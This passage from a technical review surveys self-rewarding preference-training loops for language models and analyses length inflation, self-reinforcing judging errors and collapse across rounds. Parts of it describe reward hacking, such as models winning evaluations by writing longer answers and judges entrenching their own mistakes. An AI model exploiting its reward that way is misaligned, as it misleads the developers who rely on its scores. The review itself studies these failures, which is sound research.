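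Ko and colleagues favour wide margins and Qi and colleagues favour small ones. Both used UltraFeedback and also tested on human-labelled data, so the amount of label noise in the datasets is not enough to explain the disagreement.

The value of a narrow-gap pair depends on where its label comes from. A wide gap in the labeller's score suggests that the label is right, while a narrow gap in the learner's own score suggests that the learner can learn from it. In SPA, the same score serves both purposes. Yang and colleagues found that their model's implicit reward agreed with PairRM on 54–55% of the narrow pairs and 61–63% of the wide ones. Judged against PairRM, a model that labels narrow pairs itself would therefore get almost half of them wrong, which justifies SPA's treatment of those labels as uncertain. At 55% accuracy the appropriate $\alpha$ would be 0.45, far above SPA's 0.1. When the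 label comes from another source, it adds most on these same pairs, because the model's own guesses are least reliable there.

The findings of Xiao and colleagues also fit this account, because the gap they measure is the labeller's. A pair such as E in the table can have a narrow implicit-reward margin and a wide outside gap, so both the annotation rule and the sweet-spot rule select it.

SeRA and the small-gap rule remain in conflict, since both use implicit rewards to select among pairs that already have outside labels. If they ranked the pairs in the same order, every pair the small-gap rule keeps would be among the 30% that SeRA drops. One difference is that SeRA's scoring model has already trained on the labels, so a small margin means the model failed to fit the pair. This is stronger evidence of a labelling error than a small margin on an unfamiliar pair.

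The results may also differ because one rule keeps 70% of the data and the other keeps 10%. Model size is a less likely reason, because selecting wide margins also helped models of about 7 billion parameters, close in size to the 8-billion-parameter model that Qi and colleagues trained with DPO. A team could test these explanations by training the same model separately on the pairs with the widest and narrowest margins in one dataset, using scores from a model that had seen the labels and from one that had not.

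Until then, developers can best decide how to handle pairs with narrow margins by looking at who labels them. If the model labels its own pairs, they should drop the narrow-margin ones or soften their labels. If a reliable annotator is available, they should send those pairs to the annotator first.

### Errors the model is confident about

A model can flag only errors it has some doubt about. Pair C has a wrong label that matches the model's misconception, so SPA and SeRA both keep it unchanged. The problem is worse when the model also supplies the label, because each round of training can strengthen the misconception.

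Such errors may be common. In experiments by Yang and colleagues, the model's labels differed from PairRM's on 37–39% of even the wide-margin pairs. PairRM's labels are sometimes wrong too, but a wide margin clearly doesn't guarantee a correct label.

Filtering can also remove pairs that would correct the model's mistakes. SeRA drops pair E because its label contradicts the model's judgement, even though the label is correct.

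Kim and colleagues propose extrapolation to make the check more independent of the labelling model. But extrapolation continues in the direction training has already taken, so if training has strengthened a mistake, the extrapolated model will usually be more confident in it.

Ko and colleagues average the implicit rewards from the last two rounds, with a weight of 0.7 on the newer and 0.3 on the older. This can cancel an error that arose in only one round, but not one present in both. The averaging also had little effect on which pairs were selected. Of all the pairs selected with or without it, 94% were selected both ways.

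SeRA did better than DPO and most other methods on most benchmarks when 20% and 40% of UltraFeedback's labels were swapped at random. However, random swaps are the easiest errors to detect because they contradict the pattern in the remaining labels. If annotators consistently prefer a confident tone to a correct answer, the errors are harder to detect because they follow a pattern themselves.

Better evidence comes from length, which is a systematic bias. Ko and colleagues trained TinyLlama on the pairs with the widest margins. Its implicit reward then correlated less with answer length than after training on all pairs or on pairs selected by GPT-4's scores, and its correlation with GPT-4's scores was as high as with any other selection. So a model's own margins can filter out at least one shared bias, although this is a single result on a very small model, and SPA's answers became longer.

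Different models also lead to similar selections of pairs. SeRA's selections overlapped by at least 0.83 across TinyLlama, Pythia 2.8B and Mistral 7B, whereas random selections of 70% of the pairs would overlap by about 0.54. The margins therefore reflect properties of the pairs and not just the quirks of one model. However, all three models trained on the same labels, so they could still have learned the same mistakes.

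An outside annotator can catch a confident error, but Yang and colleagues' annotation rule would never send pair C to one. A developer can correct for this by reserving part of the annotation budget for a random sample of wide-margin pairs. The rate at which annotators disagree with the model's labels in that sample can be used to estimate how many confident errors remain in the training data.

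## Creating new pairs in repeated rounds

Filtering leaves a developer with fewer pairs, and the answers in them go out of date as the model changes. A model that can judge its own answers can instead create new pairs, train on them and repeat with the improved model. SPA works this way, starting from 2,000 labelled pairs. Other methods follow the same process with different judges and ways of choosing pairs.

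### The loop and its settings

One round has five steps:

1. Collect prompts, which need no answers or labels.
2. Sample several answers to each prompt from the current model.
3. Have the same model score each answer.
4. Mark the answer with the highest score as chosen and the one with the lowest score as rejected.
5. Train on these pairs with DPO. The resulting model starts the next round.

Each round can use new prompts or reuse the same ones. Yuan and colleagues had a separate chat model write new prompts in the style of human examples. A follow-up, *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024), uses 20,000 such prompts and samples 5,000 for each of four rounds. *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2024) uses the same UltraFeedback prompts in every round.

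These three methods sample four, seven and 16 answers per prompt. If the scores of a model's answers are normally distributed, the best and worst of four answers are on average 2.1 standard deviations apart. The gap grows to 2.7 with seven answers and 3.5 with 16, and the last is close to the gap of four that worked best for Xiao and colleagues. But a larger sample also gives the judge more chances to make a mistake, and the top score out of 16 often goes to an answer that the judge overrates.

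*Meta-Rewarding* averages 11 grades per answer instead of three, so it loses fewer prompts to tied grades. Implicit rewards almost never tie.

The developer also has to pick the reference model for DPO. Chen and colleagues use the model from the previous round, so the KL penalty limits how far the model moves in each round but not in total. Suppose the judge's scores $r$ never changed and every round reached its optimum. After $T$ rounds the model would be

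$$\pi_T(y \mid x) \propto \pi_0(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\Big(\frac{T\, r(x,y)}{\beta}\Big)$$

which is also the optimum of a single round with $\beta/T$ in place of $\beta$. Two rounds at $\beta = 0.1$ would then do the same as one round at 0.05. Some of the gain from later rounds may therefore come from a weaker penalty and not from better answers or better judging.

### The results of Yuan and colleagues

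Yuan and colleagues started from the base Llama 2 70B model and fine-tuned it on 3,200 human-written answers from Open Assistant and their 1,630 judging examples. They call the resulting model iteration 1, so their three iterations contain only two rounds of self-judging and DPO.

| | Fine-tuned start | After round 1 | After round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| New preference pairs | – | 3,964 | 6,942 |
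| Win rate on AlpacaEval 2 (%) | 9.94 | 15.38 | 20.44 |
| Average answer length (characters) | 1,092 | 1,552 | 2,552 |
| Agreement with human rankings (%) | 78.7 | 80.4 | 81.7 |
| MT-Bench, all questions | 6.78 | 7.01 | 7.25 |
| MT-Bench, maths, code and reasoning | 3.83 | 4.05 | 4.17 |
| GSM8K, school mathematics (%) | 60.27 | 59.29 | 57.70 |
| ARC-Challenge, science questions (%) | 57.51 | 54.51 | 53.13 |

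The win rate doubled over the two rounds. In direct comparisons on 256 prompts, GPT-4 preferred the round 1 model to its starting point 55.5% of the time and the starting point 11.7% of the time; the rest were ties. The round 2 model beat the round 1 model by 47.7% to 12.5%. The researchers also compared answers to 50 prompts without knowing which model had written them, and ranked the models in the same order.

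But the answers became 2.3 times as long, and none of these comparisons corrected for length. The length-controlled version of AlpacaEval 2 came out a few months later. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that length may have contributed to the gains.

The two rounds improved the judge slightly, raising its agreement with human rankings by three points even though they included no judging examples. Earlier training on judging examples had already raised agreement from 65.1% to 78.7%. The team's explanation is that a model that follows instructions better also follows grading instructions better. But people wrote the answers in this test, so it doesn't measure self-reward fidelity, which concerns the model's own current answers. The trend was less clear for top-graded answers, which the loop marks as chosen. An answer with a perfect 5 was also the one people had ranked first in 41.5% of cases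 at the start, 44.3% after round 1 and 43.2% after round 2.

Two control experiments show that the loop depends on both the judging examples and the rejected answers. Without the judging examples, the model often failed to grade in the right format, and most of its grades were 4. This left only 541 usable pairs in the first round and 429 in the second, and the model improved much less. In the other experiment, the team skipped DPO and fine-tuned the model on 11,254 of its own answers that had received a perfect 5. The resulting model won 29% of comparisons with the ordinary fine-tuned model and lost 30%, so training on good answers alone brought no benefit.

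The method did not improve the win rate on AlpacaEval's mathematics and logic questions, and scores on several knowledge and reasoning tests fell. Yuan and colleagues conclude that their training mainly helps the model use its existing knowledge better. They also note that Open Assistant contains few reasoning tasks.

### Reruns on smaller models

Later papers used this loop as a baseline for their own methods, which provides an independent check on it. Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2025) ran it on two versions of Mistral 7B in *Self-Consistency of the Internal Reward Models Improves Self-Rewarding Language Models*. Zeng, Cui and colleagues (2025) ran it on Llama 3.1 8B in *ARIES*. Chen and colleagues used a Llama 3 model and Zephyr 7B, a version of Mistral 7B already trained with DPO. The last row of the table comes from *Meta-Rewarding Language Models*. All figures are length-controlled win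 rates on AlpacaEval 2, in per cent.

| Model | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 10.7 | 12.6 | 11.4 | 10.7 | – |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 23.5 | 26.7 | 24.8 | 24.0 | – |
| Zephyr 7B | 12.7 | 15.4 | 14.1 | – | – |
| Llama 3.1 8B after DPO | 17.9 | 19.3 | 18.2 | – | – |
| Llama 3 8B after DPO | 18.2 | 20.3 | 21.8 | – | – |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct, shorter answers favoured | 25.5 | 26.9 | 30.4 | 34.9 | 35.5 |

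Four of the six runs peaked after the first round. On Mistral 7B Instruct, the uncorrected win rate kept rising, from 16.1% to 28.4%, while the average answer grew from 1,549 to 2,871 characters. This run would have looked like a success if judged by the uncorrected rate alone.

The run with the largest gains deliberately favoured shorter answers and averaged 11 grades per answer, so answers growing longer and noisy grades probably explain part of the weak results elsewhere. Chen and colleagues also gave their models no training in judging, and researchers have little reason to tune a baseline carefully. All six models are far smaller than Llama 2 70B, so the reruns don't show that the original gains were due to length.

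### Training the judge as well

The loop trains the model to write better answers but gives it no direct training in judging them. *Meta-Rewarding* adds this training by having the model compare its own judgements:

1. For each prompt, take the answer whose 11 grades vary the most.
2. Show the model two of its written judgements of that answer and ask which applies the five-point scale more accurately. Repeat this for every pair of judgements, in both orders.
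3. Convert the results into Elo ratings, as in chess, giving wins in the favoured position less weight.
4. Mark the judgement with the highest rating as chosen and the one with the lowest as rejected, and drop pairs in which the chosen judgement is too long.

The model trains on pairs of judgements and pairs of answers in the first two rounds, then only on pairs of answers in the last two. This procedure needs many more written judgements than that of Yuan and colleagues, which used 12 per prompt. Grading seven answers 11 times each takes 77 judgements per prompt, and comparing those judgements takes up to 110 more.

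To keep answers from growing, the method treats all scores near the top as equally good and chooses the shortest of those answers. Among the scores near the bottom it rejects the longest. Suppose four answers have these invented grades and lengths, and "near" means within 20% of the range:

| Grade | Length (characters) | Plain loop | With length control |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.6 | 2,400 | Chosen | – |
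| 4.3 | 1,500 | – | Chosen |
| 3.0 | 1,800 | – | Rejected |
| 2.6 | 900 | Rejected | – |

Without length control, this pair would teach the model to write longer answers. Length control makes the shorter answer the chosen one, and its grade is still clearly higher than the rejected answer's. The average answer length stayed at about 2,000 characters through all four rounds.

The length-controlled win rate rose from 25.5% to 39.4%, compared with 35.5% for the same loop without judge training. Most of the improvement therefore comes from the loop with length control, and judge training adds about four points. The advantage from judge training was 0.9, 2.3, 0.6 and 4.0 points after the four rounds. It comes largely from the last round, when the model was no longer training on judgements, so a repeat of the experiment could give a noticeably different figure. On Arena-Hard, a benchmark of more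 difficult questions, the score rose from 20.6% for the original Llama 3 8B Instruct to 29.1%.

*Refining Large Language Models with Self-Generated Data Through Iterative Training*, presented at ICLR 2026, describes training one model over repeated rounds both to generate data and to critique it. The paper reports that Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models trained this way improved at following instructions and at telling good answers from bad.

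### Implicit rewards as labels

Chen and colleagues replace the written grade with the implicit reward in a method they call DICE. It starts from a model that has already had DPO training. In each round the model writes 16 answers per prompt, and the implicit reward, minus a penalty for length, picks the best and the worst:

$$r_{\text{LR}}(y) = \hat r(y) - \alpha\,|y|$$

Here $\hat r(y)$ is the implicit reward and $|y|$ is the length of the answer in characters. The team searches for the $\alpha$ at which chosen and rejected answers have about the same average length. With no penalty, the chosen answers for Zephyr 7B were on average 1,031 characters longer than the rejected ones. At $\alpha = 0.023$, they were on average 21 characters shorter.

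DICE also mixes the new pairs with old ones from UltraFeedback, a technique called experience replay. There is a particular reason to do so here. DICE computes the implicit reward from the two most recent models. In the second round, the score therefore reflects only what the model learned in the first, partly from its own labels. The original preferences can affect this score only through the replayed pairs. (SPA avoids this problem by always scoring against the same early model.)

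After two rounds, the length-controlled win rate rose from 12.7% to 20.7% for Zephyr 7B and from 18.2% to 27.6% for the Llama 3 model. With written grades, the same models reached 14.1% and 21.8%. Training Zephyr on the old pairs for two more rounds lowered its win rate to 5.0%, so the gains depended on the new answers.

Chen and colleagues also varied the length penalty and the replay in the first round with Zephyr. The table gives length-controlled win rates, with the average answer length in brackets.

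| Length penalty | New pairs only | Half new, half old |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13.3% (2,570) | 15.9% (2,600) |
| $\alpha = 0.023$ | 18.9% (2,109) | 19.0% (1,848) |
| $\alpha = 0.046$ | 14.4% (876) | 14.9% (1,185) |

Without a length penalty or replay of old pairs, training on the new pairs barely improved on the starting model's 12.7%. The length penalty accounted for almost all of the gain. With the penalty, replay added almost nothing in the first round, but over two rounds an even mix of old and new pairs gave the best result.

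The implicit reward did surprisingly well as a judge in this setting. It agreed with GPT-4o on 69.8% of 500 pairs of Zephyr's own answers, compared with 62.4% for a separate reward model trained on the same preference data and 65.6% for another trained on 555,000 pairs. Lin and colleagues had found the opposite order on most datasets. But Chen and colleagues took the 500 pairs from the DICE training set, which consists of the answers with the highest and lowest length-adjusted implicit rewards. This gave the implicit reward an advantage over the reward models, because the test used pairs it scored far apart.

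The gains did not last. Chen and colleagues saw no continued improvement beyond three rounds.

### Agreement as a check on the labels

*CREAM* (2024) checks for unreliable labels by comparing the implicit rewards from successive rounds, and gives a preference less weight when the two differ on it. Its results with Llama 3 come from five tests with fixed answers, where long answers have no advantage.

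| Average accuracy on five tests (%) | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain loop, written grades | 80.2 | 77.6 | 77.2 |
| Plain loop, implicit reward | 80.2 | 81.0 | 80.7 |
| CREAM | 80.2 | 81.7 | 83.4 |

The plain loop with implicit rewards lost some of its small gain in the second round, while *CREAM* kept improving on all five tests. On GSM8K, *CREAM* raised accuracy from 78.4% to 81.7%, while the plain loop lowered it to 77.5%. Training on written grades did worst, with lower scores than the starting model on every test except GSM8K.

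Zhou and colleagues instead compare two scores from the same model, the written grade and the implicit reward. When they ran the plain loop on Mistral 7B, the two scores disagreed on 48% to 52% of pairs in every round, about as often as they would by chance. The written grades seem to be the main cause, because this model's grades were right on only about half of the RewardBench pairs for which they gave a verdict. Mistral 7B Instruct's grades were right on about 60%.

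Their method, Self-Consistent Internal Rewards (SCIR), trains the two scores to agree. Let $P$ be the probability that one answer beats the other according to the implicit reward, and $Q$ the same probability according to the model's reply when a prompt asks it to choose between them. For each pair, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbf{1}[\text{same winner}]\;\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} + \mathbf{1}[P > \tau]\big(\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,\text{sg}[P]) + H(Q)\big) + \mathbf{1}[Q > \tau]\big(\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,\text{sg}[Q]) + H(P)\big)$$

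The first term applies DPO only when both scores rank the same answer higher. In the other two, $\mathbf{1}[P > \tau]$ is 1 if the implicit reward gives either answer a probability above $\tau = 0.7$, and 0 otherwise. When one score exceeds this threshold, the loss pulls the other towards it. The entropy $H$ is highest at a probability of one half, so including it keeps the two scores from agreeing by both staying near one half. To reduce the effects of wording and position, the model judges each pair using two versions of the prompt, with the answers in both orders, and the method averages the four results.

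On Mistral 7B, SCIR raised the length-controlled win rate from 10.8% to 24.9% in three rounds. The loop reached 14.2% with the implicit reward alone and 15.9% with a strong outside reward model. On Mistral 7B Instruct, SCIR raised the win rate from 22.1% to 34.8% in two rounds, then by only 0.2 points in the third.

Zhou and colleagues repeated the last round on Mistral 7B, removing one component each time. The model started the round at 18.5% and reached 24.9% with all components included. It reached 22.7% without the terms that make the scores agree, and 22.4% without the selection of pairs on which the scores agree. Each component helps, but neither accounts for most of the round's gain.

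Both scores come from one model, so they can be wrong in the same way. But when the two scores agreed, they matched the RewardBench labels more often than either score did alone, which suggests that agreement filters out some errors.

### Answers from different versions of the model

As a model improves, even its worst answer to a prompt may be fairly good. When the chosen and rejected answers are similar, their terms in the DPO gradient largely cancel. Temporal Self-Rewarding, a method from 2025, keeps the two answers different by taking the rejected answer from an earlier version of the model and the chosen answer from a later one.

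The labels may then partly reflect which version wrote the answer. For example, if the later version writes longer answers for reasons unrelated to quality, training on such pairs will reinforce that tendency. A length correction like the one in DICE would address this difference, but not differences that nobody has thought to measure.

### Judging steps instead of whole answers

A single grade works poorly for a long mathematical solution because one wrong line can spoil an otherwise good answer. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models*, using GPT-4o as the judge. GPT-4o agreed with human verdicts 32% of the time when it graded whole solutions and 88% of the time when it compared two possible next steps.

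The method therefore builds preference pairs from single steps. The model writes six candidates for the next step of a solution and compares each with every other. The candidate that wins most often becomes the chosen step, and the one that wins least often becomes the rejected step. The solution then continues from the chosen step. If all six tie, the method also discards the previous step and tries again from there. DPO works as usual, except that the prompt includes the solution so far.

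Zhang and colleagues compared this with the whole-answer loop on two Qwen2.5-Math models. The figures are average accuracies on six mathematics benchmarks, in per cent.

| Model and method | Fine-tuned start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, whole answers | 51.9 | 50.2 | 51.1 | 53.1 |
| 7B, steps | 51.3 | 53.8 | 54.2 | 55.7 |
| 72B, whole answers | 57.1 | 58.7 | 58.5 | 55.8 |
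| 72B, steps | 55.9 | 59.4 | 59.3 | 60.6 |

Judging steps did better at both model sizes, but the average gains are less reliable than they look. Two of the six benchmarks, taken from the AIME and AMC competitions, have only 30 and 40 questions. For the 72B model, three more correct answers on one and five more on the other account for about four fifths of the average gain. There is stronger evidence that the 7B model improved, because its accuracy on MATH, a much larger benchmark, rose by 3.8 points, compared with 1.0 point for the 72B model.

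The loop also added much less than the earlier training. Fine-tuning on prepared solutions and judgements had raised the 7B model from 36.1% to 51.3%, and the three rounds added 4.4 points. The model's accuracy in judging steps barely changed during those rounds, going from 92.8% to 92.2%. Much of its judging skill came from other models. OpenAI's o1 wrote the judgements used for fine-tuning, and the team kept those that agreed with a separate reward model trained on labelled reasoning steps.

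### Pairs made by rewriting

A developer can also make a pair by asking the model to improve an answer and marking the new version as chosen. This requires a model whose rewrites are better than its original answers, and ordinary training does not reliably produce one. When Zeng and colleagues asked a fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to rewrite its answers three times, its length-controlled win rate fell from 15.9% to 13.8%. After DPO, rewriting left this rate almost unchanged, moving it from 17.9% to 18.3%, but lowered the model's Arena-Hard score from 16.5% to 12.6%.

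ARIES (also known as EVOLVE) first uses existing preference pairs to teach the model to rewrite answers. When the prompt includes the rejected answer, the model learns to favour the chosen one as a replacement, and when the prompt includes the chosen answer, it learns not to replace it with the rejected one. ARIES trains both cases with losses that have a fixed target, as in IPO, and adds the ordinary DPO loss. After this training, three rewrites raised the win rate from 19.1% to 28.8%.

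The model then created new pairs in two rounds. In each round, it answered every prompt and rewrote its answer three times. The first version became the rejected answer and the last became the chosen one, without any judging. The win rate of the model's first answers, without rewriting, rose from 19.1% to 23.9% and then to 28.4%. The plain self-rewarding loop had reached only 18.2% after two rounds on the same base model.

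With this shortcut, every rewrite that makes an answer worse produces a wrong label. When Zeng and colleagues had an outside reward model pick the best and worst of the four versions instead, the model's first answers reached 45.0% after two rounds. A standard DPO loop, which makes pairs in the more usual way by having the same reward model rank four independent answers per prompt, reached 34.1%. Rewriting therefore seems to supply useful answers, but the model improves much more when a good judge picks the pairs than when a fixed rule does.

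In Refine-n-Judge, the model rewrites a response and then judges whether each rewrite is better than the previous version. This can remove some wrong preference labels without an outside reward model. But it also brings back the weaknesses of self-judging, including a preference for longer text, which can favour rewrites because they often add detail.

### What the loops still need from outside

These methods need no new human labels once the rounds begin, but they all start from data that people or stronger models produced. The AlpacaEval 2 win rates in the last column are length-controlled unless the table gives another measure.

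| Method | Starting model | Outside data | Rounds | Change over the rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-rewarding | Llama 2 70B | 3,200 human answers, 1,630 judging examples | 2 | 9.9% to 20.4%, without length control |
| Meta-Rewarding | Llama 3 8B Instruct | Judging examples from Open Assistant | 4 | 25.5% to 39.4% |
| DICE | Zephyr 7B | UltraFeedback pairs, about 10,000 of them for replay | 2 | 12.7% to 20.7% |
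| DICE | Llama 3 8B after DPO | The same | 2 | 18.2% to 27.6% |
| CREAM | Llama 3 | Fine-tuning data | 2 | 80.2% to 83.4%, average of five tests |
| SCIR | Mistral 7B | 5,000 Alpaca answers, the LIMA dataset, 2,000 judging examples | 3 | 10.8% to 24.9% |
| Step judging | Qwen2.5-Math 7B | 28,889 worked solutions, about 4,200 judgements from o1 | 3 | 51.3% to 55.7%, average of six maths tests |
| ARIES, fixed rule | Llama 3.1 8B | A large preference dataset for fine-tuning, 30,000 UltraFeedback pairs | 2 | 19.1% to 28.4% |

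Outside judges also influenced some of these results in less visible ways. Yuan and colleagues saved a copy of the model every 200 training steps and used Claude 2's judgments of responses to 253 prompts to decide when to stop training. Chen and colleagues chose $\beta$ for each method by its score on AlpacaEval 2, the benchmark they then used for their main results. A developer with only the model's own scores would have to make both decisions without an outside judge.

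## Detecting and preventing collapse over the rounds

Self-judging loops often improve a model for a round or two and then stall. In some runs the model then becomes much worse than it was at the start, which researchers call collapse. One likely cause is that the same weights both write the answers and judge them, which is also what makes these loops cheap.

### How training on answers changes the judge

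When a model judges its own preference data, training on a wrong label changes the weights that will judge the next round's answers. If the change makes the judge less accurate, the next round has more wrong labels, and training on those changes the judge again. A fixed dataset doesn't have this feedback because its labels stay the same throughout training.

Whether a training step helps or harms the judge depends on two gradients. Let $L_J$ be the judge's error against trusted labels, $g$ the gradient of the loss on answers, and $\eta$ the step size. For a small step,

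$$L_J(\theta - \eta g) - L_J(\theta) \approx -\eta\,\langle \nabla L_J(\theta),\, g\rangle$$

In *Understanding and Mitigating the Fragility of Self-Rewarding Optimization*, Zhu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) prove that the judge improves when the gradients for answering and judging point in similar directions, and gets worse when they point in opposite ones. They found that the gradients mostly aligned when the labels were trusted, so learning to answer better also improved the judging, but often opposed each other when the labels were unreliable. Their proofs cover a single step and don't show whether the damage must build up over several rounds.

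A separate judge doesn't remove the problem if it keeps learning from the model's answers. *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF* (Gauthier, Bach and Jordan, 2026) describes a similar feedback loop in RLHF with a retrained reward model.

### Self-reward fidelity

To track the judge, Zhu and colleagues define self-reward fidelity, which measures how closely the model's scores for its own current answers match those of a trusted outside judge. With $r_\theta$ for the model's score and $o$ for the outside judge's, both between 0 and 1,

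$$F(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[\,1 - |o(x,y) - r_\theta(x,y)|\,\big]$$

If both judges give yes-or-no verdicts, fidelity is the share of answers on which they agree. The answers must come from the current model, so a judge that does well on a fixed benchmark can still have low fidelity if it misjudges answers the model has started to write.

Fidelity is separate from answer quality, which Zhu and colleagues measure as the outside judge's average score. On ARC, a set of science questions, Qwen-3-4B started with an answer quality of 32.2% but a fidelity of 78.5%, so it often gave wrong answers but often correctly judged them to be wrong.

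High fidelity can also be misleading when most answers are good. In the main safety experiment, the outside judge rated 89.9% of the starting model's answers as safe, and the model's fidelity was 84.8%. A judge that called every answer safe would have had a fidelity of 89.9% but could not have ranked any pair. A developer should therefore also measure how often the outside judge prefers the chosen answer to the rejected one.

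### The label-flipping experiment

Zhu and colleagues ran the self-rewarding loop for three rounds on questions from SafeRLHF, a dataset for safety training. In each round the model wrote five answers per question, judged each one safe or unsafe, and trained on the resulting pairs with DPO at $\beta = 0.1$. They used OpenAI's GPT-5 as the trusted judge, so "fidelity" here means agreement with GPT-5, not with people.

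Trained on its own labels, Llama-3.1-8B improved from 89.9% to 92.2% in answer quality, and its fidelity, the share of its labels that agreed with GPT-5, rose from 84.8% to 91.1%. The team then varied the reliability of the first round's labels while keeping the model and training settings the same. Flipping a random 5% of the labels that agreed with GPT-5 lowered fidelity from 84.8% to 80.6%, and flipping 15% lowered it to 72.1%. To raise fidelity, they corrected some of the labels that disagreed.

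Correcting labels raised the final answer quality to as much as 95.6%, while flipping them lowered it. At an initial fidelity of 80.6%, answer quality rose by only 0.3 points over three rounds. At 76.3% it fell by 6.1 points, and at 72.1% by 13.3. In the most extreme case, at 17.0%, it fell from 89.9% to 11.6%.

For this model and task, steady improvement gave way to a clear decline when fidelity was about 12 points lower. Zhu and colleagues call this range a phase-transition region, though the change within it is gradual.

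### The frozen-judge control

Wrong labels would do some harm even with a judge that never changed. To separate this harm from the effect of the changing judge, Zhu and colleagues flipped labels only in the first round, then split each run into two branches. Both branches started from the same model, which had trained on the flipped labels. In one branch the current model kept judging, while in the other a frozen copy of the starting model judged all later answers and the model that wrote them continued to train.

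The table gives changes in answer quality in percentage points. Each first-round figure is the reported total change minus the reported change over the later rounds.

| Initial fidelity | Round 1 (shared) | Rounds 2 and 3, current model judges | Rounds 2 and 3, frozen judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80.6% | +1.9 | −1.6 | 0.0 to −0.1 |
| 76.3% | +1.1 | −7.2 | 0.0 to −0.1 |
| 72.1% | −0.5 | −12.8 | −0.1 |
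| 17.0% | −29.5 | −48.8 | −6.0 |

At 72.1%, the flipped labels did almost no harm in the round when the team introduced them. Nearly all the loss came later, and only in the branch where the judge had learned from those labels. This is the most direct evidence that errors compound through the judge.

The table also shows that a good first round is only weak evidence that later rounds will go well. At 76.3%, answer quality rose by 1.1 points in the first round and then fell by 7.2, so a developer who checked quality only after round 1 would have seen just the improvement.

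The figures come from single runs and are not perfectly regular. At an initial fidelity of 67.8%, the branch with a changing judge lost 9.2 points in the later rounds, less than it lost at 72.1%. The gap between the branches is too large and consistent to dismiss, but the exact position of the threshold is uncertain. The labels were also flipped at random, whereas a model's own mistakes tend to follow a pattern.

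### Collapse without added errors

Llama-3.2-3B collapsed when trained on its own preference labels with unaltered prompts. Its answer quality fell from 88.6% to 45.4% in three rounds, and its fidelity fell from 71.8% to 44.4%. CREAM's check for agreement between rounds slowed the decline, but answer quality still fell to 56.4%.

With 15% of its correct labels flipped, the larger model had about the same fidelity as the smaller model had at the start, but the larger model lost 13 points and the smaller one lost 43. One possible reason is that the larger model's added errors were random and confined to one round, while the smaller model made its own errors in every round.

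When the team corrected at least 30% of the smaller model's wrong labels, which raised its initial fidelity to about 80%, the model improved for one or two rounds and then levelled off. With fewer corrections, fidelity sometimes rose at first but answer quality did not. The fidelity a loop needs therefore varies between models, so no single threshold is safe for all of them.

The outcome also varies between tasks. On MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge, Qwen-3-4B improved from 62.4% to 69.6% in three rounds, while the fidelity of the Llama models fell. In further stress tests that changed only the training prompts, answer quality dropped sharply in many runs, including runs of models that had improved on the original prompts.

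### A proof that the loop converges

Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026) are much more optimistic in *Why Self-Rewarding Works*, arguing from theory that repeated rounds correct for a poor starting model and make the loop stable. Their reward is the plain log-probability, $r_t(x,y) = \log \pi_t(y \mid x)$, where $\pi_t$ is the model after $t$ rounds.

Their central quantity is the condition number, which measures how unsure the model is of its own favourite answer. If $y_t^*(x)$ is the answer to which the model gives the highest probability,

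$$\kappa_t = \mathbb{E}_x\left[\frac{1}{\pi_t(y_t^*(x) \mid x)}\right]$$

A model that always gives its favourite answer a probability of one half has a condition number of 2. The number grows quickly with answer length, because an answer's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities. If every token in a 100-token favourite answer has a probability of 0.9, the answer's probability is $0.9^{100}$, or about 1 in 38,000, so the condition number is about 38,000. With 300 such tokens, it is about 50 trillion.

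The first result limits what one round can do. A round fails on a prompt if the new model still gives its favourite answer a probability of one half or less. With $n$ training samples and a set $\Pi$ of models that training could produce, there are difficult cases in which every method fails at a rate of at least roughly

$$\sqrt{\frac{\kappa_0 \log|\Pi|}{n}}$$

With a condition number of 38,000, one round needs well over 38,000 samples before this bound allows a low failure rate. The bound describes a worst case and omits some logarithmic factors, so it does not predict how often a particular model will fail.

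The second result covers $T$ rounds. The chance that the final model gives its favourite answer a probability of $1-\delta$ or less is at most about

$$\frac{S + I_T}{\gamma\delta\sqrt{n}}, \qquad S = c^{-1/2}, \qquad I_T = \kappa_0^{1/2}\,\big(1+\sqrt{nc}\big)^{-(T-1)/2}$$

Here $c$ is the lowest probability that the model gives its most likely answer on any prompt in any round, and $\gamma$ is the smallest gap in log-probability between that answer and the second most likely. Only $I_T$ contains the starting model's condition number, and $I_T$ shrinks exponentially with more rounds. Fu and colleagues conclude that the influence of a bad starting model disappears.

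The definition of $c$ undermines this conclusion. It covers every round, including the start, so $\kappa_0$ can never exceed $1/c$. This means $I_T$ is never larger than $S$, even after one round, and extra rounds can at most halve the bound. The starting model's low confidence remains in $S$, which does not shrink with $T$. In the 100-token example, $S$ is at least 194. With 10,000 samples per round, and ignoring $\gamma$, $\delta$ and the omitted factors, the bound is at least 1.9, which is uninformative because a probability cannot exceed 1.

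### Confidence without correctness

Even a much tighter version of this proof would guarantee only that the model becomes confident, because the theorem defines the "optimal" answer as the model's own most likely answer, whether or not it is true.

Putting the log-probability into the formula for the best model under a KL penalty shows what each ideal round does:

$$\pi_{t+1}(y \mid x) \propto \pi_t(y \mid x)^{\,1 + 1/\beta}$$

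Suppose a model is asked for the capital of Australia and answers Sydney 60% of the time and Canberra 40%. At $\beta = 1$, each round squares the probabilities and rescales them, so the probability of Sydney rises to 69%, then 84%, then 96%. At $\beta = 0.1$, it reaches 99% in a single round. Both runs succeed by the theorem's definition, although the model has become almost certain of a wrong answer. If it had started with a small preference for Canberra, the same process would have made it almost certain of Canberra.

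Fu and colleagues acknowledge that the early rounds do not fit any outside preference, so their result is compatible with the collapse Zhu and colleagues measured. A loop can become more stable in the sense of the proof while its answers become less accurate. The two groups also studied different judges, since the model in the safety experiments gave explicit verdicts.

### Shrinking variety

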